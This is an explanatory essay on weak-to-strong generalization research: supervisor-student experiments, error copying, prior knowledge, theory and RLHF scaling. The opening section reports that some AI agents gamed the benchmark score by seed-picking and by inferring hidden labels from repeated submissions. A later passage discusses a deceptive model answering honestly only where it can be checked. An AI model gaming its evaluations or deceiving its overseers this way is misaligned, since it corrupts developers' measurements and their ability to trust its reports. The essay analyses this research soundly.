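Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They reached a PGR of 0.97. The comparison is uneven because the two human researchers could have worked at most 336 hours in their seven days. But the agents scored far higher, and some of their methods were simple. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples about which the supervisor was most confident, then continued on the full dataset at a lower learning rate.

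The 0.97 is less reliable than an ordinary test result because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment, but each submission returned a PGR on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set.

Some agents went further and gamed the score. They tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest, or worked out hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions. On math and coding tasks, they found ways to get the answers without using either the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. The researchers had predicted none of this. They found that limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says in its summary of the study, *Automated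 Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it detected and disqualified these entries.

Better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not used to develop their methods. The researchers applied two methods from the preference task to judging math and coding answers, changing only their settings. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where the best hand-tuned result was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding, where it relied on judgements that the strong model could not make well without training. The gains were therefore not just an artefact of repeated scoring, although they depended on the task.

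Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full write-up it had scored 0.78, well below the best.

The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own predictions. Before fine-tuning the strong model, the researchers prompt it to choose the better of two replies, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. They then estimate how often the weak labels are wrong for each kind of example, calculate a new probability for each label, and train the strong model on these probabilities. They use the trained model's predictions to revise the labels again, and repeat the process.

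An invented case shows why this may have failed on Sonnet 4. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. If the base model gives A a 0.8 probability of being better, the corrected probability for A is:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The label changes from B to A. If the base model gives A only 0.52, the same calculation yields about 0.42, and the label remains B. According to Wen and colleagues, the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model on the production data were too weak to correct many labels.

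This resembles the explanation Burns and colleagues proposed for their own poor results, that base models don't readily represent which reply a rater would prefer. But one trial is weak evidence for it, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit an ability the model had. They asked it only for a one-letter answer, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first.

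## Why students beat their supervisors: copied mistakes and prior knowledge

With unlimited data and training, a student flexible enough to reproduce its supervisor would copy it exactly, giving a PGR of zero. Real students have limited data, and pretraining has taught them things that the supervisor never learned. In their forum talk, Burns and colleagues called it an open question how closely a student would copy its supervisor under these conditions.

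If a small supervisor model labels film reviews with 70% accuracy, a student that judges every review correctly will match 70% of the labels, while one that predicts the supervisor's answers will match all of them. With enough data, training would therefore lead the student to copy the supervisor, mistakes included. But while pretraining probably gives the student a representation of whether a writer likes something, it gives no ready-made representation of which reviews a particular small model gets wrong. The student would have to learn that from the labels, and a few thousand may be too few, even if they are enough to learn the task.

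If this is right, a student should become more accurate early in training, while it learns the task, and less accurate later, as it learns the supervisor's errors.

### Overfitting to the weak labels

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on ground truth often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Accuracy typically kept rising throughout training when the two models were closer in size.

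A model overfits when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, usually because it has memorised individual examples over several epochs. A student partway through its first epoch hasn't seen any example twice. It is learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which also holds for new examples. It can therefore keep getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels for new reviews while getting worse at judging the reviews themselves.

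To estimate the damage, the researchers used ground-truth labels to find the point in training when each student was most accurate. The table compares PGR at that point with PGR under two stopping rules that need no ground truth.

| Students | Compared with | Gain in PGR from ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | End of training | About 5 points |
| Text | End of training | 15 points |
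| Text | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Text, student much larger than supervisor | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| The same, with the confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 points |

Using weak labels to decide when to stop training recovers only part of the accuracy lost to overfitting, because a student can keep getting better at matching those labels after its true accuracy has peaked. With the confidence loss, stopping at that peak improves accuracy much less, so the confidence loss probably prevents much of the overfitting.

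Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The text students also trained for two epochs, so ordinary memorisation may explain some of their decline. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the reward modeling students, which trained for only one epoch.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a more severe decline in public models. They trained models to predict which of two replies people would judge less harmful. GPT-2-Base, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, was 90.95% accurate and supervised the three larger ones. The students' accuracy fell with more training epochs, and GPT-2-XL, the largest, ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2-XL's greater ability to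 fit the weak labels. But each student trained repeatedly on only 4,000 weak labels, so it may also have memorised some of them.

### How many mistakes students copy

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is a more direct measure of copying. The table below uses ten invented film reviews to show how agreement relates to accuracy. The supervisor is right about seven of them.

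| Student | Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 100% |
| Corrects one error | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 80% | 90% |
| Corrects two errors but makes a new one | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 70% |
| Makes no errors | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 70% |
| Corrects every error but makes three new ones | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 40% |

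A perfect student agrees with the supervisor only where the supervisor is right, so its agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy of 70%. A student with higher agreement must share some of the supervisor's errors. Agreement of 70% or lower doesn't rule out shared errors, though. The student that corrects two errors and makes a new one also agrees with the supervisor 70% of the time, but it repeats one of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on just the examples that the supervisor got wrong.

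With plain finetuning, agreement between student and supervisor was high on all three tasks and at every model size, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were repeating some of their supervisors' mistakes. But not every shared mistake is copied. Two models with the same pretraining data may both miss the same sarcastic joke, and if the ground-truth label is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error. A ceiling model, which never sees the weak labels, would probably share some errors with the supervisor too.

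Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially on the supervisors' errors. This surprised the researchers because they had trained every student to imitate its supervisor, without early stopping for this comparison, and a larger network has more capacity to fit its labels. The trend also held when they measured how closely the two models' probabilities matched, not just their answers. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work on distillation, the training of one model on another's predictions, which also found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other even when they have the capacity.

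The largest students overfit most but copy the fewest errors. Both can be true because overfitting is a decline from a student's own peak. For example, a large student that repeats 30% of its supervisor's errors at its peak and 50% by the end of training would have overfitted more than a small student that repeats 80% throughout, but it would still copy fewer errors.

The trend might not hold with much longer training. Burns and colleagues limit their conclusion to finetuning with relatively little data, and GPT-2-XL fell below its supervisor, which suggests that a large student can eventually learn a small model's errors.

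The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a handful of the settings where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. On a yes-or-no task, this happens only when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. Both measures include the examples that both models get right, but agreement also includes the errors the student repeats, while accuracy includes the ones it corrects.

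### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 negative film reviews, 70 of them plainly worded and 30 full of sarcastic praise. It gets 30 labels wrong.

If the errors are random, they fall on about 21 of the plain reviews and 9 of the sarcastic ones, so roughly 70% of the labels are right in any group of similar reviews. Training pulls the student towards the group's average label, which is on the correct side of 50%, so the student can get every review right. More data makes the average more reliable. A single label is right 70% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent labels is right about 98% of the time.

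If the supervisor instead takes all the sarcastic praise at face value, the labels are again 70% accurate, but every label on a sarcastic review is wrong. Averaging doesn't remove these errors because they all follow the same pattern, and more data makes that pattern clearer. A student that can recognise sarcasm can learn to label it positive, while the errors would look closer to random noise to a student that can't tell sarcastic reviews from plain ones. So whether an error is systematic depends partly on which patterns the student can detect.

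Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting, using the science dataset SciQ. They recorded how a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family represented each example internally, as a long list of numbers called features. The supervisors and students were both linear probes, but the supervisors could use only the first few features, while the students could use all of them and so could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000.

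The researchers compared three kinds of labels:

| Labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers | Students improved little on the supervisor |
| Ground truth with random labels flipped, at the same accuracy as the supervisor | Students were much more accurate than their labels |
| Answers of a supervisor with 300 features, with random labels flipped | Students reached about the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips |

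In the mixed case, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. This may explain why an experiment with ordinary finetuning failed. The researchers added random noise to the weak labels to make them harder to copy. The students matched the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. A loss function designed for noisy labels didn't help either.

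Even the students that could reproduce the supervisor exactly didn't quite do so. The researchers attribute this to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights in the probe.

They then finetuned full language models on several of the text datasets, using labels with as many errors as a weak supervisor's but on different examples. In separate versions, they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the shortest texts, random texts, the texts the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it got right with the most confidence.

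PGR varied widely between these versions even though the labels were equally accurate. With a real supervisor's errors, students often improved and then overfit. When the errors were on the longest texts, they overfit much sooner, probably because "reverse the answer if the text is long" is an easy rule to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Errors were easiest to copy in the test where the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, and this almost eliminated the gain.

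Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a student will do. If two supervisors are both 70% accurate, the one with less predictable errors may produce a much better student.

### What the student already knows

Students also beat their supervisors because they already know something about the task. Burns and colleagues looked for this knowledge by training linear probes on the student network's final layer. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features, so it does well only if the network already represents the answer in a fairly simple form. The table shows average accuracy on a subset of the text datasets.

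| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, with ground truth | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with ground truth | 78% |
| Finetuning on ground truth | 82% |

Both probes were trained on ground truth, so the difference between 72% and 78% comes from first finetuning the network on weak labels. Although those labels contained many errors, finetuning on them made the correct answers easier to read from the network and closed 60% of the gap to full finetuning on ground truth. The 78% probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student simply finetuned on weak labels, so the student's network held more information about the right answers than its output showed.

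The researchers compare this with a 2023 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that a model finetuned on biased labels can give biased answers while still representing the intended concept well. The comparison suggests a two-stage method in which weak labels first make the concept easier to read and another technique then finds it. This experiment used ground-truth labels to find the concept, so developers could not get the 78% result without correct labels.

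The experiment also doesn't prove that the student had all this knowledge before finetuning. Most of the weak labels were right, and the student could have learned something new from them. The 72% doesn't rule out that it already had the knowledge, because the base model may represent some of what it knows in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Prompting gives clearer evidence of prior knowledge. On seven of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly labeled examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights. Most models did poorly, but the largest came close to their finetuned accuracy on many tasks. A model can hardly learn science or ethics from five examples, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. When the five examples had weak labels instead, accuracy was lower, but the largest students still matched or beat students finetuned on weak labels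 in the usual way. Prior knowledge also fits the earlier result that PGR on text tasks rose with student size, since larger students have more knowledge for the labels to bring out.

The student's prior knowledge may be only part of the explanation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a supervisor's errors were to those of the strong model before weak-to-strong training. Students gained less when the errors were more similar (a correlation of −0.85). Some of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the models, and controlling for that difference reduced it to −0.35.

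One reason could be that a student with different blind spots can better correct its supervisor. But the supervisor may also know things the student doesn't. Goel and colleagues conclude that drawing out the student's knowledge and passing on the supervisor's both contribute to the gain. They argue that a student combining both kinds of knowledge could do much better than the usual ceiling. If so, PGR can overstate how much of the gain comes from knowledge the student already had.

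### What later theory supports

Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 prove parts of this account for models much simpler than GPT-4. Yao and colleagues start with the cost of imitation. If D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's, and C is a constant, then:

supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

When the student imitates its supervisor perfectly, D is zero and their errors are equal. The student has to disagree with its supervisor to do much better, but training on weak labels tends to reduce disagreement. The result requires little more than that the models give every possible answer a probability above zero. It doesn't guarantee that the student will improve on its supervisor, since the student's error may be higher or lower.

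Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated too. In their experiments, longer training brought both the students' accuracy and their calibration closer to the supervisor's. The supervisor, GPT-2-Base, was better calibrated than the larger models, so the students became better calibrated as they became less accurate.

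They also prove a stronger result, which extends earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

Here disagreement is guaranteed to help, under these conditions:

- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, so that a blend of any two is also available. This holds if finetuning changes only a final linear layer, but not in general if it changes the whole network.
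- One of those functions gives exactly the right answers.
- Training finds the best fit to unlimited weak labels, using the reverse KL divergence. This is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that swaps the roles the two models have in the usual loss.

The theorem is for a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number for each input, and the researchers treat the numbers for all inputs together as one probability distribution. OpenAI's main experiments finetuned whole networks with ordinary cross-entropy, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Yao and colleagues also prove results that relax some of these conditions, but these add error terms or need other assumptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a convex set. Its analysis also suggests that it can help to make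 the student's predictions more certain, which the confidence loss does.

The guaranteed gain depends on whether the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly. If it can, their disagreement falls to zero, and so does the guaranteed gain. If it cannot, some disagreement remains however long it trains, and under these assumptions that disagreement consists of supervisor errors the student has failed to copy. The guarantee can therefore include a gain even with unlimited data without contradicting the starting puzzle.

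Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for a simple kind of linear student. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student copies the first part, filters out the second, and adds whatever error it would have made with correct labels. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent the larger share of that error and 3 when it can represent only the smaller share. This agrees with OpenAI's tests of labels that were equally accurate but contained different errors.

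Limited data alone can let a student outperform its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student and supervisor of the same size, with no early stopping. They prove that the student does better only when the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. They cite a large 2025 study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that the gain in language models also shrinks once the number of labels passes some point.

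*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) comes closer to the rise and fall that OpenAI observed. It analyses a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. When data is abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can then get worse if trained for too long.

Prior knowledge is harder to study with theorems, because a theorem has to specify what pretraining taught the student. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for features that the supervisor can't capture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less about the student's knowledge. In its model of reward learning, each task depends on one direction in a large space of inputs. Pretraining has narrowed the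 search to a smaller region that contains this direction, and the student has to find the direction with the supervisor's help.

They prove that the student can do this, and that the number of training steps it needs depends on the size of the smaller region rather than the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional region, the parts of the student that began close enough to the right direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it, where 1 is exact. The student also kept what it had learned about a second task. This supports the idea that weak labels can draw out a feature that pretraining has only roughly located.

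The proof relies on assumptions that OpenAI's experiments don't meet. The student and supervisor are two-layer networks, the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each task. The function linking the target direction to the reward must be symmetric around zero. The student also generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them from the relevant region, whereas OpenAI's students received a fixed set of examples.

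The supervisor in Awano and Suzuki's proof is already very accurate on its one task, whereas a GPT-2-level model gets 38% of its answers wrong. They count the student as surpassing this supervisor because it learns the target feature and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the supervisor lacks. On the target task itself, the supervisor's error limits how closely the student is guaranteed to find the right direction. The theorem therefore explains how a student can learn from a good specialist without forgetting other skills, but not how GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor on the task it was learning.

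## How the experiments differ from humans supervising superhuman AI

The students in OpenAI's experiments had trouble learning their supervisors' mistakes, but a superhuman model may learn human mistakes more easily. Burns and colleagues call this concern imitation saliency. Their second concern, pretraining leakage, is that pretraining had already taught the students a good deal about the tasks, which may not be true for a superhuman model. Either difference could mean that weak labels worked better in the experiments than they will when people supervise superhuman models.

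### Imitation saliency

Pretraining on human writing gives a language model a lot of practice at predicting what people think and say, so a superhuman model built in a similar way will probably be very good at it. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the answers of small language models, and larger students copied fewer of those models' errors.

Suppose security reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe, and all of them overlook the same subtle flaw. A student model like those in the 2023 experiments would have to learn this error from the labels alone. A future model may already have learned in pretraining which flaws reviewers tend to miss, so a few labels might be enough to make it predict the reviewers' judgments rather than whether the programs are safe.

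Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse after plain finetuning. Future models won't necessarily copy people, because a model that is better at predicting reviewers' judgments may also be better at telling whether code is safe. Nobody knows which of these abilities finetuning would bring out.

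### With the supervisor's answer in the prompt

To find out what happens when copying is easy, the researchers added a line to every example: "I think this is correct. What do you think?" They wrote "incorrect" instead if the supervisor had judged the answer wrong, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgment by reading a single word.

| | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, supervisor's answer in the prompt |
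|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 28 points, as in the forum talk's example, the confidence loss would gain about 22 points on the original tasks and 1.3 points with the answer in the prompt. Plain finetuning would gain less than a tenth of a point. The 1.3 points correspond to recovering 0.046 of the gap, and the uncertainty on that fraction is more than twice its size. The average gain is therefore not clearly different from zero, although the loss did help noticeably on several tasks.

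The confidence loss probably failed because it reinforces whatever the student currently answers. The loss has little weight early in training, and a student needs very few examples to learn to read a word from the prompt. By the time the loss reaches full strength, the student's own answer may simply be the supervisor's. If both models give an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, the student's 0.3 will normally round to 0, and with α at 0.75 the training target is:

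0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.075

The loss would then make the student more certain of the supervisor's answer.

This is an extreme case because the student doesn't have to predict the supervisor. A future model would have to work out from a program what a reviewer would say about it, and it would sometimes guess wrong, if only because reviewers disagree. The added line also makes copying work perfectly on new examples. Future models will probably be somewhere between the 2023 students and these, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly PGR falls between the two.

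But the test does show that weak labels don't necessarily draw out an ability just because the strong model has it. The researchers started from the same kind of base models, asked the same questions and used supervisors that were no less accurate. They only made the supervisor's answers easier to copy, and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

### Human errors and small models' errors

People's mistakes may also differ in kind from those of small models. Many human misconceptions appear often in written text, which would make them easy for a language model to predict.

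*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students tend to gain less when their errors resemble the supervisor's. If people and AI systems make less similar errors than two models from the same family do, a student might correct more of a human supervisor's mistakes than a small model's.

Using human supervisors would settle this directly. In the 2023 version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label examples for the strongest models of the day and checking whether the results look similar. In the ICML version, they instead suggest using people working outside their expertise. Adults may be the harder test, because pretraining data probably contain far more of adults' mistaken opinions about medicine or law than of eight-year-olds' mistakes in arithmetic, which would make the adults easier for a model to imitate.

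Such a study would also have to allow for chance when counting the errors that a student corrects. *Great Models Think Alike* sorts examples by whether the supervisor and a strong model finetuned on correct labels get them right. A student sometimes answers correctly where both are wrong, which looks like knowledge that neither had. But the researchers found that finetuning the models on the other half of the training data, with correct labels both times, can change about 10% of predictions, so some apparent corrections are probably luck.

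### Pretraining leakage

The GPT-4 family learned from text that people wrote, and much of that text is relevant to the tasks in the experiments. Burns and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least implicitly. Even if a model never saw the exact test question, a forum thread that explains well why leaves are green would help it with many questions about photosynthesis.

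No person will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The model may instead acquire this knowledge by learning to predict other data or through trial and error in reinforcement learning. For example, a model that has practised designing circuits may correctly predict that a design will fail for a reason no engineer has ever described. The researchers call such knowledge latent, and they expect it to be harder to draw out than knowledge that people expressed in the training data.

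The results across the three tasks partly fit this worry. Weak labels worked best on the text datasets, which resemble material that is common online. They worked worst on reward modeling, where the task was to predict the choices of OpenAI's raters. Those choices were private and unlikely to appear in pretraining data. But the models had also seen many chess games between good players, and PGR was still close to zero with the smallest chess supervisors. The tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

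### What prompting reveals

A model may be able to do a task without finetuning if pretraining has made the task familiar. In the prompting experiment, the largest models came close to their finetuned accuracy on many text tasks when given only five correctly labelled examples, so the ability that the weak labels were supposed to elicit was easy to bring out.

Burns and colleagues used SciQ, CosmosQA, QuAIL, Social IQa and the justice, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS. For SciQ, they told the model in the prompt that a science question and an answer would follow, and asked it to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Accuracy also rose sharply for the largest models when the prompt contained no examples.

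For the largest students, even five weak labels in the prompt worked about as well as plain finetuning on thousands of them. If a supervisor is 62% accurate, a set of five labels will contain nearly two errors on average and will be entirely correct only about 9% of the time. Such labels can do little more than show the model what kind of answer to give. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting, so prompting did not bring out all of the students' ability.

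These results don't prove that leakage was responsible, because a model could also answer well after learning the underlying science from text without similar questions. The researchers conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. A prompted base model produces a likely continuation based on its pretraining data, so it should do best on tasks it has often seen people do. Finetuning rewards the model for the right output, regardless of how the model came to know it. This is one reason the researchers concentrated on finetuning, but they left testing the conjecture to future work.

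Prompting would be a poor substitute on questions that people usually get wrong. If most text about a question repeats a popular misconception, the most likely continuation is that misconception, even if the model has information from which it could work out the right answer.

### The image test

Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the students could not have seen any answers in pretraining. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes. The researchers trained a linear probe on each student using 40,000 photographs, then tested it on another 10,000.

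| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet. (The released code gives somewhat higher PGRs for what appears to be the same experiment.) A student can therefore improve on its supervisor without having seen labelled answers in pretraining. Prompting could not have produced the result either, because these networks don't take written instructions.

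The DINO results only partly address this worry. The DINO networks had never seen the class labels, but the classes are ordinary categories that anyone can recognize in a photograph. A network that represents similar-looking images in similar ways already mostly separates buses from bananas, so it only has to learn which label goes with each group. A future model may not represent safe and unsafe programs as two such distinct groups.

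The experiment also can't show how much leakage raised the scores on the text tasks, because it used different models, a different task and a different kind of training. The stronger student had the lower PGR and finished 10.7 points below its ceiling. This looks more like the trend on chess than on text, although two students are too few to establish a trend. Only a linear layer learned from AlexNet's labels, so the students may have been unable to copy many of the errors in them, and the test therefore doesn't address imitation saliency.

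In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the role of pretraining in a simplified mathematical model. The student has to find one direction in a space with many dimensions, and pretraining gives it a rough first estimate. Earlier work had proved that learning can fail from a random starting point. Yao, Wang and colleagues prove that the student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining puts it close enough to the right direction, but that it stops improving at a level set by the supervisor's bias. The student needs a good starting point in this model, but the theorem doesn't show whether a language model has to get one from reading people's answers.

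A closer test would use reinforcement learning to teach a language model a skill that no text in its pretraining data describes. Researchers could then check whether a weak supervisor's labels draw out judgements that depend on that skill.

### Methods that work on one task

Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting. They could choose a method for each task because they had ground truth to check the results against. Developers of a superhuman model would have to choose without it, and a bad choice can make results worse, as the confidence loss did on a few of the text datasets. The researchers describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them.

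The experiments also used simple tasks. In the forum talk, Burns said that most were classification tasks and that the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Supervising a long plan or a large program could be harder, because the supervisor could make many more kinds of mistakes than on a yes-or-no question.

### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's researchers did not use their reward models to train an assistant. If they had, reinforcement learning could have pushed the assistant towards bad replies that the reward models overrated.

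Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies are bad ones that the reward model wrongly rates above all good replies. A user who gets one random reply has a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. If the developer generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Reinforcement learning can search for such replies even more thoroughly. A high PGR on an ordinary test set would do little to rule out this problem, because these replies are rare there.

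Burns and colleagues suggest that if the student's judgements are too fragile to train another model against, people could instead consult the student by hand as an "oracle". This would put less optimization pressure on its judgements, because nobody would be training a model to score well on them. But people would still need some reason to believe the oracle's answers to questions they couldn't check.

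### What the larger plan assumes

The experiments were part of a plan to align a model that could then do alignment research itself. Burns and colleagues list the assumptions behind this plan in an appendix. They say these assumptions may not be valid and that researchers should test them or work to make them true.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Base models are not deceptive | Pretraining produces a capable model without long-term goals of its own, so it doesn't pretend to be aligned |
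| The wanted concepts are natural to the model | A superhuman base model has a concept such as honesty in a form that people would endorse and can draw out |
| The concepts are robust enough | The model's judgements hold up when developers optimize against them, or developers only need to do so a little |
| A moderately superhuman model is enough | The first model that can automate alignment research is not too far beyond its supervisors |
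| Progress is gradual | Somewhat superhuman models exist for long enough to help align much stronger ones |
| Questions of human values can wait | Developers can avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical disputes |
| People use aligned AI wisely | Misuse and social disruption are separate problems (added in the ICML version) |

The assumption about deception matters because the experiments give no evidence on it. In the forum talk, Burns described the goal as making a model honest. He said that a model that is lying should know it, so developers only have to get it to say so. That might work for a model that represents the truth but has learned to give other answers. But a model that deliberately deceived its developers could answer correctly where they could check and falsely elsewhere, and they could not use their labels to tell it from an honest model.

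The researchers name four abilities that would be useful to draw out of a superhuman model: judging whether an action is safe, whether a statement is true, whether a response follows instructions, and whether code has security flaws. Ideally, they would draw out several related abilities and check that the answers agree. Burns said which would be easiest was an open question. He compared judging whether a response follows instructions to reward modeling, the task on which weak labels did worst.

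The researchers give an example in which the gap between supervisor and model is at most four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) of "effective compute", a measure that normally counts better algorithms as well as more calculation. Their experiments covered gaps of up to a factor of ten million. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because there is no established way to measure how far a model is beyond a human reviewer on this scale. A model might be far better than people at finding security flaws but worse at judging what a user wants. A smaller gap wouldn't necessarily help either, since the reward modeling results were poor even when the two models were fairly close in size.

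### Does this mean RLHF will fail?

OpenAI's researchers have drawn both stronger and weaker conclusions from the same results. In their statements, "naive" means that developers use human ratings directly, without methods for learning more from flawed ratings.

| Source | Prediction for superhuman models |
|---|---|
| 2023 paper, abstract | Techniques like RLHF "may scale poorly" |
| 2023 paper, introduction | Naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" |
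| 2023 paper, results | Naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" |
| Blog post, December 2023 | Naive human supervision "could scale poorly" |
| Forum talk, posted February 2024 | Techniques like RLHF "probably won't scale" |
| ICML version, introduction | Naive RLHF "may scale poorly" |
| ICML version, results | Naive human-level supervision "will be insufficient" |

Burns and colleagues changed "will likely" to "may" in the introduction, which made it consistent with the abstract. They kept the firmest wording in the results section, so they did not soften their claims throughout the paper.

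The best evidence for the prediction comes from reward modeling, the step of RLHF that the experiments reproduced, where PGR stayed at about 10% regardless of student size. At that PGR, with a supervisor at 61% accuracy, a more capable model that raised the ceiling from 71% to 81% would improve the student only from 62% to 63%. Better models would therefore produce only slightly better reward models, leaving most of their extra ability unused.

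Even so, the student in this example is more accurate than its supervisor. The results suggest that RLHF could leave developers with a reward model that is only slightly better than their raters, but not worse. The experiments did not measure which mistakes remain or what happens when an assistant is trained against a reward model that makes them, and whether such a model would be dangerous depends on both.

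One argument for the stronger wording is that the real problem is probably harder than the experiments. If plain finetuning recovers so little when the supervisor's errors are hard to copy and the tasks are familiar from pretraining, it should do even worse without those advantages. This is reasonable for those two differences, but others may make the real problem easier. Human supervisors can take more time over a hard case, look things up or decline to label an example, and their errors may overlap less with the model's. Finetuning also scaled well on the text tasks, where larger students recovered a larger share of the gap.

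The evidence therefore supports the wording "may scale poorly". Saying "will likely" also requires assuming that human preferences about superhuman work will behave like OpenAI's ChatGPT data, and not like the text tasks or the public preference datasets, on which later researchers got very uneven results. "Will be insufficient" is an even stronger claim, since it firmly predicts the behavior of systems that nobody had tested.

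Most versions of the prediction also apply only to RLHF without further work. Better methods could change the outcome, but the one method from Anthropic's automated agents that researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear improvement.
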